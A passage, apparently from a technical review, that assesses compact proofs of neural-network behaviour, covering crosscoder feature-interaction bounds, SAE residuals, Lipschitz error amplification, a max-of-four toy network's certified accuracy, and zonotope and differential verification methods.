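The paper then drops the biases from the metric, on the grounds that they don't depend on the features. This leaves $|p_j|$ for each non-dominant feature, which is the sound bound derived above, so the mistakes do not affect the metric. A correct proof keeps the neuron's bias with the dominant feature and counts the output bias once. Any constant the layer outputs when no feature is active needs its own term, because each $g^l_v$ must be zero at zero strength. A decoder bias could match this constant, but the paper sets the decoder biases to zero.

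An appendix extends the method to several dominant features per neuron and splits the ReLU in the same way. If the dominant features contribute 3 in total and the rest −2, the neuron outputs 1, but the split gives $\text{ReLU}(3) + \text{ReLU}(-2) = 3$. The split never underestimates the output, so it limits how far the output can exceed the approximation, but a bound on a norm must also limit how far the output can fall below it. As with one feature, comparing the full sum with the dominant part fixes this, and the error is then at most the size of the remaining sum.

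### A different dominant feature for every input

Correcting the algebra leaves another gap. The dominant feature depends on the input as well as the neuron, so whether feature $v$ counts at a neuron depends on the other active features. This breaks the requirement that $g^l_v$ depend on $u_v$ alone. *Interactions between crosscoder features* acknowledges that it picks a new dominant feature for each data point. It says the proof should extend to this case because the pattern of dominant features is correlated across data points, but does not give the extension.

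The gap matters because the proof is supposed to save computation. To find the dominant feature, the checker has to calculate every active feature's contribution to the neuron. Adding up those contributions gives the neuron's exact input, and applying ReLU gives its exact output, so the checker no longer needs a bound on the interaction error.

Choosing one dominant feature per neuron for the whole dataset would satisfy the requirement but give a very loose bound. The paper's crosscoder has 1,536 features, with an average of 20 active on each token, so a typical feature is active on about 1.3% of tokens. On the other tokens, the chosen feature contributes nothing and every active feature counts as error.

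Gross described to Filan a method that checks features in pairs. At each point in the network, the method calculates how much every other feature contributes relative to the dominant one, then adds up these contributions using the triangle inequality. He estimated that this takes as much compute as running the network n² times, where n is the number of features.

For an MLP, we can make this precise without finding the dominant feature for each input. Let $g^l_v$ be the layer's response to feature $v$ alone minus its response to no features. At a single neuron, the interaction error is then at most $2\sum_{v\ne d}|p_v|$. The factor of 2 appears because each non-dominant feature can cause an error twice, once by shifting the neuron's input and once through its own $g^l_v$. Each of these features also forms a pair with the dominant one, in which its own contribution is the smaller. Therefore

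$$2\sum_{v \ne d}|p_v| \ \le\ 2\sum_{i<j}\min\big(|p_i|, |p_j|\big),$$

and the right-hand side treats all features alike. The checker can compute each pair's term in advance at the largest strengths the proof allows, weight it by $\|w_k\|$ and add it up over all neurons. With 1,536 features, the table has about 1.2 million entries, however large the dataset is. A token with 20 active features then requires 190 look-ups.

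This bound is sound but loose. For contributions of 5, −2 and 1, the smaller magnitudes in the three pairs are 2, 1 and 1, so the bound is twice their sum, or 8. With a bias of −1, the actual error is 1. The bound is loosest when many features contribute about equally. For 20 equal contributions, the sum over pairs has 190 terms, even though only 19 features are non-dominant. The bound works well only if most neurons respond mainly to one feature.

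A proof could avoid checking pairs of features by treating every active feature as an error term for every other, which needs a table with only one entry per feature. Gross expected the resulting errors to be "horrendous", since with 100 active features each would have 99 error terms. Checking every triple could take as much work as running the network on the dataset, because 1,536 features form about 600 million triples. He suggested starting with pairs, measuring where they fail, and checking triples only there.

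### Training a crosscoder to have fewer interactions

The size of the interaction error depends on how evenly features share each neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer story-writing model. The 17-point crosscoder has 1,536 features, twice the model's width of 768.

The paper reports the dominant feature's share, which is $|p_d|$ divided by the sum of all the $|p_v|$ at a neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the average share is 30%, compared with the 5% that 20 equal contributions would give. At a neuron with a share of 30%, the other contributions add up to 2.3 times the dominant one, so the bound on the error is more than twice the size of the term kept in the proof.

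The sizes of the non-dominant contributions can also serve as a training penalty. The experimenters averaged $|p_v|$ over non-dominant features, neurons, layers and data points, multiplied the average by a strength $\lambda$, and added it to the reconstruction loss. The share could rise from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. It reached 80% with a 20% increase in loss at $\lambda = 1000$, and 92% with a 25% increase at $\lambda = 2000$.

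This looks like a good trade for a proof. Reconstruction loss is a squared error, so a 20% increase raises the root-mean-square residual by only about 10%. At a neuron where the dominant contribution has an 80% share, the other contributions add up to a quarter of it.

A high share doesn't show how much the dominant feature contributes to the model's performance, so the experimenters also removed features and measured the model's loss. They report loss recovered, where 0% is the result of removing every feature in that layer. In the second layer at $\lambda = 200$, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron and token retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. At $\lambda = 1000$, removing the second-largest feature lowered the loss recovered by 1 percentage point, and removing the dominant feature lowered it by 38 points.

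The same tests show that the penalty does more damage than the reconstruction loss suggests. At $\lambda = 1000$, squared error rose by 20%, but the second layer's reconstruction recovered only half as much loss as it did without the penalty, even with all features kept. This is presumably because much of the added error lies in directions that matter to later layers. The problem is worse in deeper layers. Across the crosscoders, the full reconstruction recovered over 90% of the loss on average in the first layer but 13% in the last, where the residual is already a serious problem before any interaction error.

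The trade-off between share and reconstruction loss was very similar in Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. That range is a factor of about 70, not three orders of magnitude as the paper describes it. The trade-off also held in a larger TinyStories model and in crosscoders up to eight times the model's width. These comparisons measure share and reconstruction loss, so they don't show whether the dominant feature retains as much performance in larger models. The paper also notes that TinyStories-33M has unusually interpretable neurons.

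In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, by contrast, the reconstruction loss rose steeply when the penalty pushed the dominant share past 60%. Earlier work had found that each of this network's neurons combines at least a sine and a cosine component, and both carry information the network needs. The steep rise is therefore good evidence that the metric reflects real mixing, and it means a proof about such a network can't avoid the interaction error by retraining the crosscoder.

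The metric also helps locate the interactions. In the crosscoder without the penalty, the nine strongest pairs all include the same feature, which responds to conflict and plot twists. Handling that feature separately might remove a good part of the error. Grouping the penalized crosscoder's features by interaction strength gave 73 clusters. When a language model picked which of five features belonged to a cluster, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This result supports the metric as a research tool but doesn't test the bound.

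### Comparison with Shapley-Taylor indices

The interaction metric ignores interactions among non-dominant features, so the paper compares it with a more complete measure. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extended the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. Let $F(T)$ be a neuron's output when only the features in the set $T$ are active. The interaction of features $i$ and $j$ in the presence of $T$ is

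$$\delta_{ij}F(T) = F(T \cup \{i,j\}) - F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T \cup \{j\}) + F(T),$$

which is zero if adding $j$ has the same effect with $i$ as without it. To get the index for a pair, one puts all the features in random order, takes $T$ to be those that come before both $i$ and $j$, and averages over all orders. A single feature's index is its effect when it is added to nothing. All the indices together add up to the neuron's output minus its output with no features.

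For contributions of 5, −2 and 1 with a bias of −1, the single features score 4, 0 and 0. The first feature's interactions with the second and third are −2 and 1, and the second and third don't interact. These scores and interactions add up to 3, the neuron's output. The interaction metric gives the same sizes for the interactions, 2 and 1, without the signs. For contributions of 3, −2 and −2 with no bias, the pair indices are −1.67, −1.67 and 0.33, but the metric gives 2 and 2 and leaves out the interaction between the two smaller features.

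The metric takes far less computation than the index. With 20 active features, computing the index exactly means evaluating the neuron on all $2^{20}$ subsets (about a million) for every neuron and token, whereas the metric needs only the 20 contributions. The experimenters therefore estimated the index from a sample of feature orders, using their own program, which ran more than 100 times faster than the standard library and agreed with it to within 1%. Removing features by the index gave results similar to removing them by the metric. Measured by the index, the penalty also moves the neurons' output from pairs of features to single features.

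This agreement suggests that ignoring interactions among the smaller features loses little, but it doesn't show that pairwise terms are enough for a proof. As Dhamdhere and colleagues explain, the highest-order terms also include all interactions of orders above their own. If a neuron outputs 3 only when three particular features are all active, each of the three pairs gets an index of 1, although no pair has any effect without the third feature.

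### Attention scores

Attention is harder to treat feature by feature because it combines several positions in the text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* begins with the scores that determine how much attention position $i$ pays to position $j$. It first computes the average activation $\mu_i$ at each position and trains the crosscoder on the difference from that average, so the reconstruction is $x_i = \mu_i + W_{\text{dec}}u_i$. The score is the dot product of a query from position $i$ and a key from position $j$. Each has an average part and a part specific to the text, so the score splits into four terms:

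| Query | Key | What the term captures |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | Which positions the head favors regardless of the text, such as the last few tokens |
| Average | Specific | Tokens that attract attention from every position |
| Specific | Average | Query tokens that raise or lower their scores overall |
| Specific | Specific | Particular pairs of query and key tokens |

If queries and keys were single numbers, with a query of $2 + 0.5$ and a key of $3 + 1$, the score of 10 would split into 6, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. In practice, the third term usually has almost the same value for every key position, so it has little effect. Softmax gives the same weights when every score changes by the same amount.

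The last term splits further into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{n} u_{i,m}\,u_{j,n}\,C_{mn}, \qquad C_{mn} = (W_Q W_{\text{dec}}\hat e_m)^\top (W_K W_{\text{dec}}\hat e_n).$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Because this is an identity, the checker can compute every $C_{mn}$ in advance and get the exact scores of the reconstructions without bounding interactions.

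According to the paper, this should make attention patterns very efficient to compute, but the coefficients save work only if the checker can ignore most of the terms in the double sum. With 20 active features at each position, that sum has 400 terms. The configuration on Hugging Face divides a width of 768 among 16 heads, so each query and key has 48 entries. A checker could instead store a query and a key for each feature, add up the active ones at each position, and get the score for each pair of positions with 48 multiplications.

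The paper finds that the coefficients are quite sparse and shows an example in which one pair of features is much stronger than the others. If this is typical, a proof could keep a few strong pairs and bound the rest. But even small omissions would matter, because softmax exponentiates its inputs.

### Attention outputs and layer normalization

Exact scores are not enough to calculate an attention head's output. Each attention weight depends on the features at every position the head can attend to, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. The head multiplies these weights by vectors that also depend on the features. Suppose a head copies the name "Tom" from an earlier sentence to the current position. The crosscoder's single feature vector for the current position includes "Tom" even before the head runs, but no calculation from the features at that position alone can produce it. The proof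 has to include the earlier token and show that the head attends to it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* leaves this part of attention to future work and gives no interaction metric for it.

Layer normalization, which the paper has not analyzed in detail either, mixes features because it divides by a spread that depends on all of them. Suppose 20 features are active with equal strength, their directions are perpendicular, and the entries of each direction average to zero. In 768 dimensions, before learned scaling, the layer's output for each feature alone has norm about 27.7, and these 20 outputs add up to a vector of norm about 124. The layer's output for all the features together points in the same direction but has norm about 27.7, so the interaction error is about 96, more than three times the size of the output.

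Part of this problem seems easy to solve. Once the spread of the reconstruction is known, dividing by it is linear, and the features no longer interact. The checker can calculate the spread from a precomputed table of dot products between feature directions, which takes at most 400 look-ups for 20 active features. Each feature's function would then depend on its own strength and on this one shared number. The real activation's spread differs slightly from the reconstruction's, but the layer's Lipschitz constant already accounts for this.

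## Whether the final bound still says anything

The recursion ends with a radius around the last reconstruction, which can be valid but useless. Whether it is useful depends on how it compares with the margin by which the network's answer outscores the alternatives.

### The test for one prediction

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the last activation with that token's output direction. These scores are the model's logits, and the token with the highest logit is its prediction. Let $w_i$ be the output direction of the predicted token and $w_j$ that of a rival. At the reconstruction, the first leads the second by the logit gap $g_{ij} = (w_i - w_j)^\top \hat a$. The real activation is $\hat a + e$, so the real gap is

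$$(w_i - w_j)^\top(\hat a + e) \ \ge\ g_{ij} - \varepsilon\,\|w_i - w_j\|.$$

The proof certifies the prediction only if $\varepsilon\,\|w_i - w_j\| < g_{ij}$ for every rival $j$. If this inequality fails for some rival, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains an activation at which that rival scores at least as high as token $i$. The network may still score token $i$ highest on the real input, but the radius alone isn't enough to prove it.

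Suppose an activation at the last layer lies at distance 100 from the average activation, the SAE explains 90% of the variance, $\|w_i - w_j\| = 1$ and the gap is 5. The unexplained 10% is a share of squared length, so a typical residual has norm $\sqrt{0.1} \times 100 \approx 32$. The test requires a norm below 5, so it fails by a factor of about six, even with no later layers to amplify the error. A radius that covered every input would be larger still.

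If the same SAE were at an earlier layer and the later layers had a combined Lipschitz constant of 1 and no transition errors, the residual would still have to be below 5. The unexplained share of the variance could then be at most $(5/100)^2 = 0.25\%$, so the SAE would have to explain at least 99.75%. With a combined constant of 10, it would have to explain at least 99.9975%.

Amplification alone can also make the bound vacuous. In the earlier 12-layer example with $K = 2$, the error grew to 41 even though the initial radius was 0.01, which for this activation means explaining 99.999999% of the variance. A better SAE wouldn't have fixed that proof. Residual size is a separate cause, and a smoother network wouldn't help with a residual of 32 at the last layer.

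Such a residual may not change the network's prediction. In 768 dimensions, a vector of norm 32 pointing in a random direction typically changes the gap by about 1.1, because only a small part of it lies along $w_i - w_j$, so the lead of 5 would almost always remain. The proof has to allow for a change of 32 because it doesn't rule out a residual that points entirely in the rival's favor.

A theorem about accuracy combines the results of many such tests. If 30% of the dataset passes and the certified token is correct each time, accuracy is at least 30%, even if the bound proves nothing about the other 70%.

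Bounds on the loss weaken more gradually. If $\varepsilon\,\|w_i - w_j\|$ is at most $D$ for every rival of the correct token, the usual loss (the negative natural log of the correct token's probability) rises by at most $D$. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8. If the loss at the reconstruction is 3 and $D = 6$, the bound is 9. This still beats the uniform guess, even though the proof can't certify any prediction with a gap of 5. With $D = 32$, the bound is 35, which is worse than the uniform guess, so the loss bound is vacuous too.

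### Certified accuracy on a toy task

Gross and colleagues computed complete bounds for a network small enough to run on every input, so one can see exactly how much each shortcut loosens the bound. They split the network's weight matrices into a simple part they understood and a leftover. They did not use an SAE, but the leftover plays the same role as an SAE's residual.

The network takes four integers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, activations with 32 entries, and no MLP or normalization. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points and found the same algorithm in all of them. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

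| Proof | Certified accuracy | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Best subcubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Subcubic, attention leftover bounded after multiplying matrices in pairs | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Subcubic, attention leftover bounded one matrix at a time | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |
| Subcubic, direct-path leftover bounded by singular values | 0.0000034 | $2^{21}$ |

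Each proof is named for how its computation grows with vocabulary size. The cubic proof considers sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all such sequences drawn from a given input, it is right on that input. At most about a million cases then cover all 16.8 million sequences. As Gross told Filan, the only fact this step needs about the network is that it gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

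A subcubic proof can't check every triple of numbers, so it takes the worst value of some components separately, even when no single input produces all those values together. This lowers its certified accuracy by 25 percentage points.

The last row concerns the direct path, through which the final number affects the output without passing through the attention head. Its actual contributions to the logits are only about 2.5 in size, while the head typically gives the number it copies a lead of about 22. Yet when the proof bounds the direct path's leftover by its largest singular value, it certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Most of the certified ones are probably among the 64 sequences that repeat one number four times. A better bound on the same leftover, which takes about the same amount of computation, raises the certified accuracy to 0.633.

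Even the proof in the last row gives a better bound than brute force would with the same amount of computation. By the paper's estimates, $2^{21}$ operations are about a quarter of what brute force needs for a single sequence. A proof can therefore lie well above the brute-force line from the start of this report and still be vacuous.

### How the attention error compounds

Before scaling, the network's attention scores come from a product of four matrices: an embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and another embedding. The dominant pattern in this product gives larger numbers higher scores. In the copy that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this pattern has a singular value of about 7,440, and the next largest is just under 15.

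Multiplying the matrices out takes more computation than the shortest proofs allow. Gross and colleagues therefore split each matrix into its leading patterns and a leftover that looks like noise. Any product that includes a leading pattern takes little work to compute exactly, so the proof has to bound only the product of the four leftovers. It bounds the largest difference between two entries in the same row of that product, which is the most the product can shift the model's output toward one number over another.

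| How the checker bounds the difference | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftovers (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply them in pairs, then bound the final product | 5.67 |
| Take the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 |
| Bound one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The results of 5.67 and 97 both come from the same inequality. For a row vector $\mathbf a$ and a matrix $B$,

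$$(\mathbf aB)_i - (\mathbf aB)_j \ \le\ \sum_k |a_k|\,\max_{p,q}\,(B_{kp} - B_{kq}).$$

If $\mathbf a = (1,1)$ and $B$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 3, then $\mathbf aB = (3,3)$ and the true difference is 0, but the bound is 6. The absolute values discard the signs that made the two contributions cancel. A checker that multiplies the matrices in pairs uses the inequality once, while the recursive version discards signs at every multiplication.

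Bounds based on singular values are loose for another reason. Multiplying the largest singular values of separate matrices assumes that their directions of greatest stretch line up, as multiplying Lipschitz constants does. The largest singular values of the four leftovers are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, but the largest singular value of the full matrix product is only 7.6.

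How much these errors matter depends on the gaps between attention scores. Before scaling, the score rises by about 7 each time the number increases by 1. Errors of 1.85 and 5.67 are smaller than that, so they can't change which number receives the most attention, and the certified accuracy drops only from 0.702 to 0.675. With an error of 97, about 14 times the size of that rise, the proof can guarantee that the largest number receives the most attention only when it exceeds every smaller number in the sequence by at least 14, which is true of about 40% of sequences. The certified accuracy is lower, at 0.316, partly because the largest number also has to receive enough attention to determine the output. An error of 2,732 is larger than the whole range of scores.

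Gross and colleagues say in their main text that compounding the errors of the separate matrices gives a trivial bound on performance. The Frobenius norms are consistent with this claim, but in their results the recursive bound still certifies about 30% accuracy.

In this network the checker can always recover the exact value by multiplying the matrices, which takes almost no compute at this size. That option is rarely available in deeper networks. Gross told Filan that multiplying matrices would be feasible even in large models, but that with nonlinearities between them the checker has to consider all the ways the nonlinearities might interact. This takes about as much compute as running the network on every input.

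### The verdict on the crosscoder proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that its bounds are non-vacuous within a given MLP layer, but that it cannot obtain such bounds for the full model.

The paper supports the claim about a single layer with a plot of crosscoders trained with different interaction penalties. The plot shows the dominant feature's share at each neuron, the reconstruction loss and the average interaction. It doesn't show a certified bound on the layer's output, or a margin to compare such a bound with.

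The error at a neuron is at most the sum of the non-dominant contributions, so the share limits how large the error can be relative to the term the proof keeps. If we call the bound non-vacuous when the error is smaller than that term, a neuron needs a share above 50%. On average, the penalized crosscoders reach this level and the ordinary one does not.

A high share at every neuron still doesn't guarantee a useful bound on the layer. For example, a layer might have 500 neurons whose output columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The dominant feature contributes 4 at five of the neurons and −4 at the other 495, and the remaining features contribute 1 in total at each neuron, so the share is always 80%. Keeping only the dominant features gives an output of norm $4\sqrt5 \approx 9$, because ReLU sets the 495 negative neurons to zero. The error bound still includes an error of 1 from each of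 those neurons, so it comes to $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$, more than twice the norm of the output.

The plot therefore supports the narrower claim that the penalty makes interaction errors small relative to the dominant term at a typical neuron. The single-layer bound also takes the reconstruction as input, so it leaves out the radius carried in from earlier layers.

The paper has no complete bound for attention or normalization, so its claim about the full model is an expectation, not a computed result. The claim is still easy to believe, because the share of the loss recovered fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even before any worst-case reasoning. A proof that relied on the last layer's reconstruction could certify at most 13% of the performance at stake in that layer, even if every other error were zero.

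Gross had predicted this outcome to Filan in March 2025, four weeks into the project. He said the bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points, and that the guarantee from propagating the ball would weaken very quickly.

His condition conflicts with the aim of a short proof. With 1,536 features, the pairwise check takes about as much compute as 2.4 million runs of the network on single feature vectors. That is less than running the model on all 2.1 million training stories, because each story is many tokens long. If the number of features were close to the number of data points, the pairwise check would take far more compute than brute force. Gross acknowledged that he had not worked out whether the crosscoder proof would save any computation, and said it would be "at least slightly embarrassing" if it didn't.

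### Certified and observed sensitivity

Comparing a transformer's certified Lipschitz constant with how strongly it responds to small changes would help show how much of the amplification is real, but such comparisons are scarce. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It limits the size of the weight matrices throughout training, which makes it possible to compute a bound for the whole network by adding and multiplying the constants of its components.

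A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token of web text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required loosening the weight limits until the bound reached $10^{264}$. A bound that large allows a change far smaller than a computer's rounding error to alter the output completely.

Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of its activations was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

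This evidence is indirect because it concerns the size of activations, not how far apart two similar inputs end up. It does limit how much the distance between two inputs can grow when they don't start close together. If the activations have 768 entries, none above 160 in magnitude, any two of them lie within about 8,900 of each other. So if two inputs in that batch started at least 1 apart, the distance between them can't have grown by a factor of more than about 8,900. The figures give no limit for inputs that started much closer together.

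In a smaller experiment, the same group tested sensitivity directly by training two image classifiers without attention, both about 45% accurate, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. When they attacked 2,000 test images with growing perturbations, the network with the smaller bound stayed more accurate. The bounds therefore ranked these two networks correctly by sensitivity, though a network with a bound 500 times smaller isn't necessarily 500 times less sensitive.

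A certificate also depends on the code that implements the network. Luo and colleagues describe LipsFormer as a transformer with a provably bounded Lipschitz constant, which it achieves by replacing normalization, attention and skip connections with Lipschitz versions. Newhouse and colleagues point out that LipsFormer doesn't constrain its weights during training. They add that its official implementation sets to zero a small constant used to normalize queries and keys, which may leave the network with no finite bound.

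*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that, for attention on inputs of limited norm, worst-case growth with the square root of the text's length is tight for moderate lengths. On real text, however, Castin and colleagues measured growth in BERT that was closer to the fourth root.

At 1,024 tokens, these two rates differ by a factor of 5.7. A proof that lost that factor at each of 12 layers would lose a factor of about a billion in total. This is only an illustration, since it treats growth rates as if they were measured constants.

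Bounds measured on single components are moderately loose. The recursive bound in the max-of-four network was about 50 times the true value, and Ladner and Althoff's certificates for one SAE were four to ten times the residuals their attack found. Multiplying such factors over many layers produces astronomically large bounds.

### Does looseness measure missing understanding?

Gross defends compact proofs by attributing loose bounds, and by extension vacuous ones, to gaps in the researcher's understanding rather than a defect in the method. He told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he looked closer and found something about the network that he hadn't understood. His example is a network trained on modular addition, which approximates an integral by adding up the areas of boxes under a curve. The bounds for this network were poor. The researchers knew which boxes it used,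 but not why its overestimates and underestimates canceled as well as they did.

The max-of-four results give this view some support. Across the 151 networks, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the attention scores were closer to the single pattern the interpretation describes. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for 41% of the variation. But the effect was small, since a network one standard deviation above average in this ratio gained only about 2.6 percentage points of certified accuracy relative to its true accuracy.

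We can test the defense by keeping the interpretation fixed and changing only the arithmetic. The proofs that certify 0.675 and 0.316 both rest on the same account of how the network attends to large numbers, but only one multiplies the leftover matrices in pairs. The difference between the bounds therefore depends on how much multiplication the proof is allowed, not on how well it explains the algorithm.

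Gross and colleagues would answer that someone who understood why the leftover errors combine harmlessly wouldn't need to multiply them. But they say they lack this understanding, and in the 2024 paper they speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't compound across layers.

In high dimensions, the vectors in nearly every random set are close to perpendicular to each other, and mathematicians know exactly why. But any particular set might be an exception, and proving that it isn't means computing the dot product of every pair. Gross said that a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. A researcher can therefore understand why the vectors are almost certainly close to perpendicular and still be able to prove only a loose bound.

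Gross separates how an algorithm gets the right answer from how a particular network comes to follow that algorithm. In the proofs for max-of-four and for group operations, essentially all of the work goes into explaining the second. He compares this to explaining how a person grows, where a complete explanation would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill them.

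If understanding a network includes ruling out every such poison, then a loose bound measures missing understanding almost by definition, but it would be weak evidence about whether the researcher has the algorithm right. Gross seems to concede this in his plan for the crosscoder project. He proposed to study only the interactions between features and to ignore the propagation of error bounds, which he called uninteresting and attributed to the difference between the worst case and the random case.

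His defense works best for those interactions. A large interaction error points to particular neurons and pairs of features, and someone can then investigate what they compute together. The defense also applies to some extent to the residual, since Engels and colleagues found that much of an SAE's error is predictable from the activation and so presumably has structure left to explain. It is much weaker for amplification, where a huge constant may reflect only the proof's assumption that the worst directions of every layer line up.

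Gross did not expect compact proofs to give non-vacuous bounds for models in actual use unless developers were willing to retrain those models to fit the available interpretation. Otherwise, he said, a proof would amount to running the model and merging a few nearly identical cases, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. He guessed that most existing interpretations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would make the bound vacuous.

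## Sound ways to tighten the bound

A proof can get a tighter bound by using more information about the later layers, the residual or the inputs, but this makes the proof longer. Researchers can also train the network or the dictionary to make the bound tighter, which adds nothing to the proof's length. Brute force takes one run of the network per input, so a calculation that takes more compute than one run has to cover many inputs at once to be more efficient.

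### Slopes near the reconstruction

Suppose the later layers compute

$$f(a) = 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(3a_1) + \text{ReLU}(a_2),$$

the reconstruction is $(2, 1)$, the error radius is 0.1, and the proof has to show that the output is at least 1.4. At the reconstruction the output is $0.6 + 1 = 1.6$, so the proof succeeds if the residual can lower it by at most 0.2.

The usual product-of-norms bound is too loose for this. The input weights multiply the two entries by 3 and 1, so their spectral norm is 3. The output weights $(0.1, 1)$ have norm 1.005. The product is 3.015, so the bound allows a change of 0.30 and guarantees only 1.30.

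Within the ball, though, both neurons stay on, because the first neuron's input is 6 and can change by at most 0.3, and the second's is 1 and can change by at most 0.1. ReLU therefore has no effect, and $f(a) = 0.3a_1 + a_2$. The slope $(0.3, 1)$ has norm 1.044, so $f$ can change by at most 0.104 and must be at least 1.496, which proves the claim.

The product of norms is looser because it combines the largest stretch from each set of weights as if both could apply to the same residual, when the input weights stretch the first entry most and the output weights stretch the second. Once the checker has established which neurons are on, it can multiply the two sets of weights together. The bound tightens more when a neuron stays off. At the reconstruction $(2, -1)$, the second neuron contributes nothing anywhere in the ball, and the output changes by at most 0.03.

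Finding which neurons stay on takes little computation. With 20 active features, the checker adds 20 precomputed columns to get every neuron's input at the reconstruction. Computing the slope takes more. For a single number, such as one logit gap, it takes a backward pass, which needs about as much compute as running the layer. For a Lipschitz constant that covers all the outputs of an MLP with 768-entry activations, multiplying the weight matrices takes about 384 times as much compute as running the MLP once. That is too much to repeat for every token, so the checker has to reuse each local constant for many tokens.

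Local slopes also require a small residual. If an activation has 768 entries and norm 100, and a neuron's input weights have norm 1 and point in a random direction, the neuron's input is typically about 3.6 in magnitude. A residual of norm 32, as in the earlier example, could shift that input by up to 32 in either direction. Almost every neuron could then be either on or off, so the local bound is hardly better than a global one.

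*BlockCert* (2025) approximates a transformer one block at a time and combines the blocks' errors using their Lipschitz constants, in a theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean. It certifies local constants for selected MLP layers of TinyLlama, a small open language model. It measures the block errors on a set of test prompts and assumes the Lipschitz property for the network as a whole. The theorem is sound, but the resulting bound is only as reliable as those measurements and that assumption.

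### Describing the residual by more than its norm

A radius of 0.1 allows the whole residual to lie in the second entry, where $f$ is steepest. Suppose we also know that $|e_1| \le 0.1$ and $|e_2| \le 0.02$. The output can then change by at most $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.05$, so the guaranteed bound is 1.55.

To use such information over several layers, the checker has to track the source of each part of the error. Zonotopes are a standard way to do this. A zonotope is a set of vectors, each equal to a fixed center plus a sum of fixed directions, where each direction is multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1 called an error symbol. In the example, $e_1 = 0.1s_1$ and $e_2 = 0.02s_2$, so the output is $1.6 + 0.03s_1 + 0.02s_2$. If a later layer subtracts two quantities that contain the same symbol, the symbol cancels. Bounds on absolute values lose this cancellation, which is how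 the recursive bound in the max-of-four network grew from 1.85 to 97.

Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, and so does a ReLU that is always on or always off over the set. A ReLU that could be either is unstable, and it needs a new symbol to cover the error of approximating it by a line. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ for inputs between 0 and 1. The first ReLU is always on and the second is unstable. The paper obtains an output range of 0 to 3, which is no tighter than plain interval arithmetic, because its new symbol is twice as large as necessary. Using the tightest pair of parallel lines around the ReLU gives a range of 0 to 2.5, and the true range is 0 to 2.

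Linear bound propagation uses similar lines but usually works backward from one output. In this network, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is at most $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1/2$, so the output is at most $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5$, which never exceeds 2.5. The upper and lower lines don't need to be parallel, so the method can choose the lower one separately. It also avoids tracking a growing list of symbols, but it first needs a range for every intermediate neuron. Ladner and Althoff used this family of methods to bound the residual of the SAE itself.

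Both methods lengthen the proof. If each of the residual's 768 entries has its own symbol, most linear layers have to process 769 vectors instead of one, and every unstable ReLU adds another. A zonotope for a single token would take hundreds of times as much compute as running the network on that token, so a zonotope saves compute only if it covers at least hundreds of tokens. The checker can reduce the work by merging old symbols into a plain box, but the merged symbols no longer cancel.

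### Bounding the difference between two runs

A zonotope that covers many tokens has to be wide, so it gives loose bounds on the output. But the recursion uses only the distance between $f(a)$ and $f(\hat a)$, the outputs of the same layer on two nearby inputs, and differential verification bounds that distance directly.

In a linear layer, the biases cancel and the difference between the two runs is multiplied by the weights. At a ReLU, if the inputs differ by $\delta$, the outputs differ by between 0 and $\delta$, whether or not the neuron is on. For the function $f$ above, with $|e_1| \le 0.1$ and $|e_2| \le 0.02$, the first neuron's input changes by at most 0.3, which changes the output by at most 0.03. The second neuron adds at most 0.02, so the bound of 0.05 holds for every reconstruction in the plane. If the checker bounded the two runs separately, with both entries between −5 and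 5, each output could range from 0 to 6.5, so the bound on their difference would be 6.5.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses this idea to compare two different networks on the same input, by bounding the difference between them at every layer. Athavale and colleagues adapted it to one network with two different inputs, which is the case the residual needs. The difficulty was to describe pairs of inputs that range widely but stay close together. If both runs share one symbol, the calculation covers only pairs of identical inputs, which is unsound. If each run has its own symbol, the calculation also covers pairs that are far apart. Their solution gives the two runs one large shared symbol and a small separate one each. For an entry between 0 and 1, with the two runs at most 0.1 apart, this gives

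$$\hat a_i = 0.5 + 0.45s_0 + 0.05s_1, \qquad a_i = 0.5 + 0.45s_0 + 0.05s_2.$$

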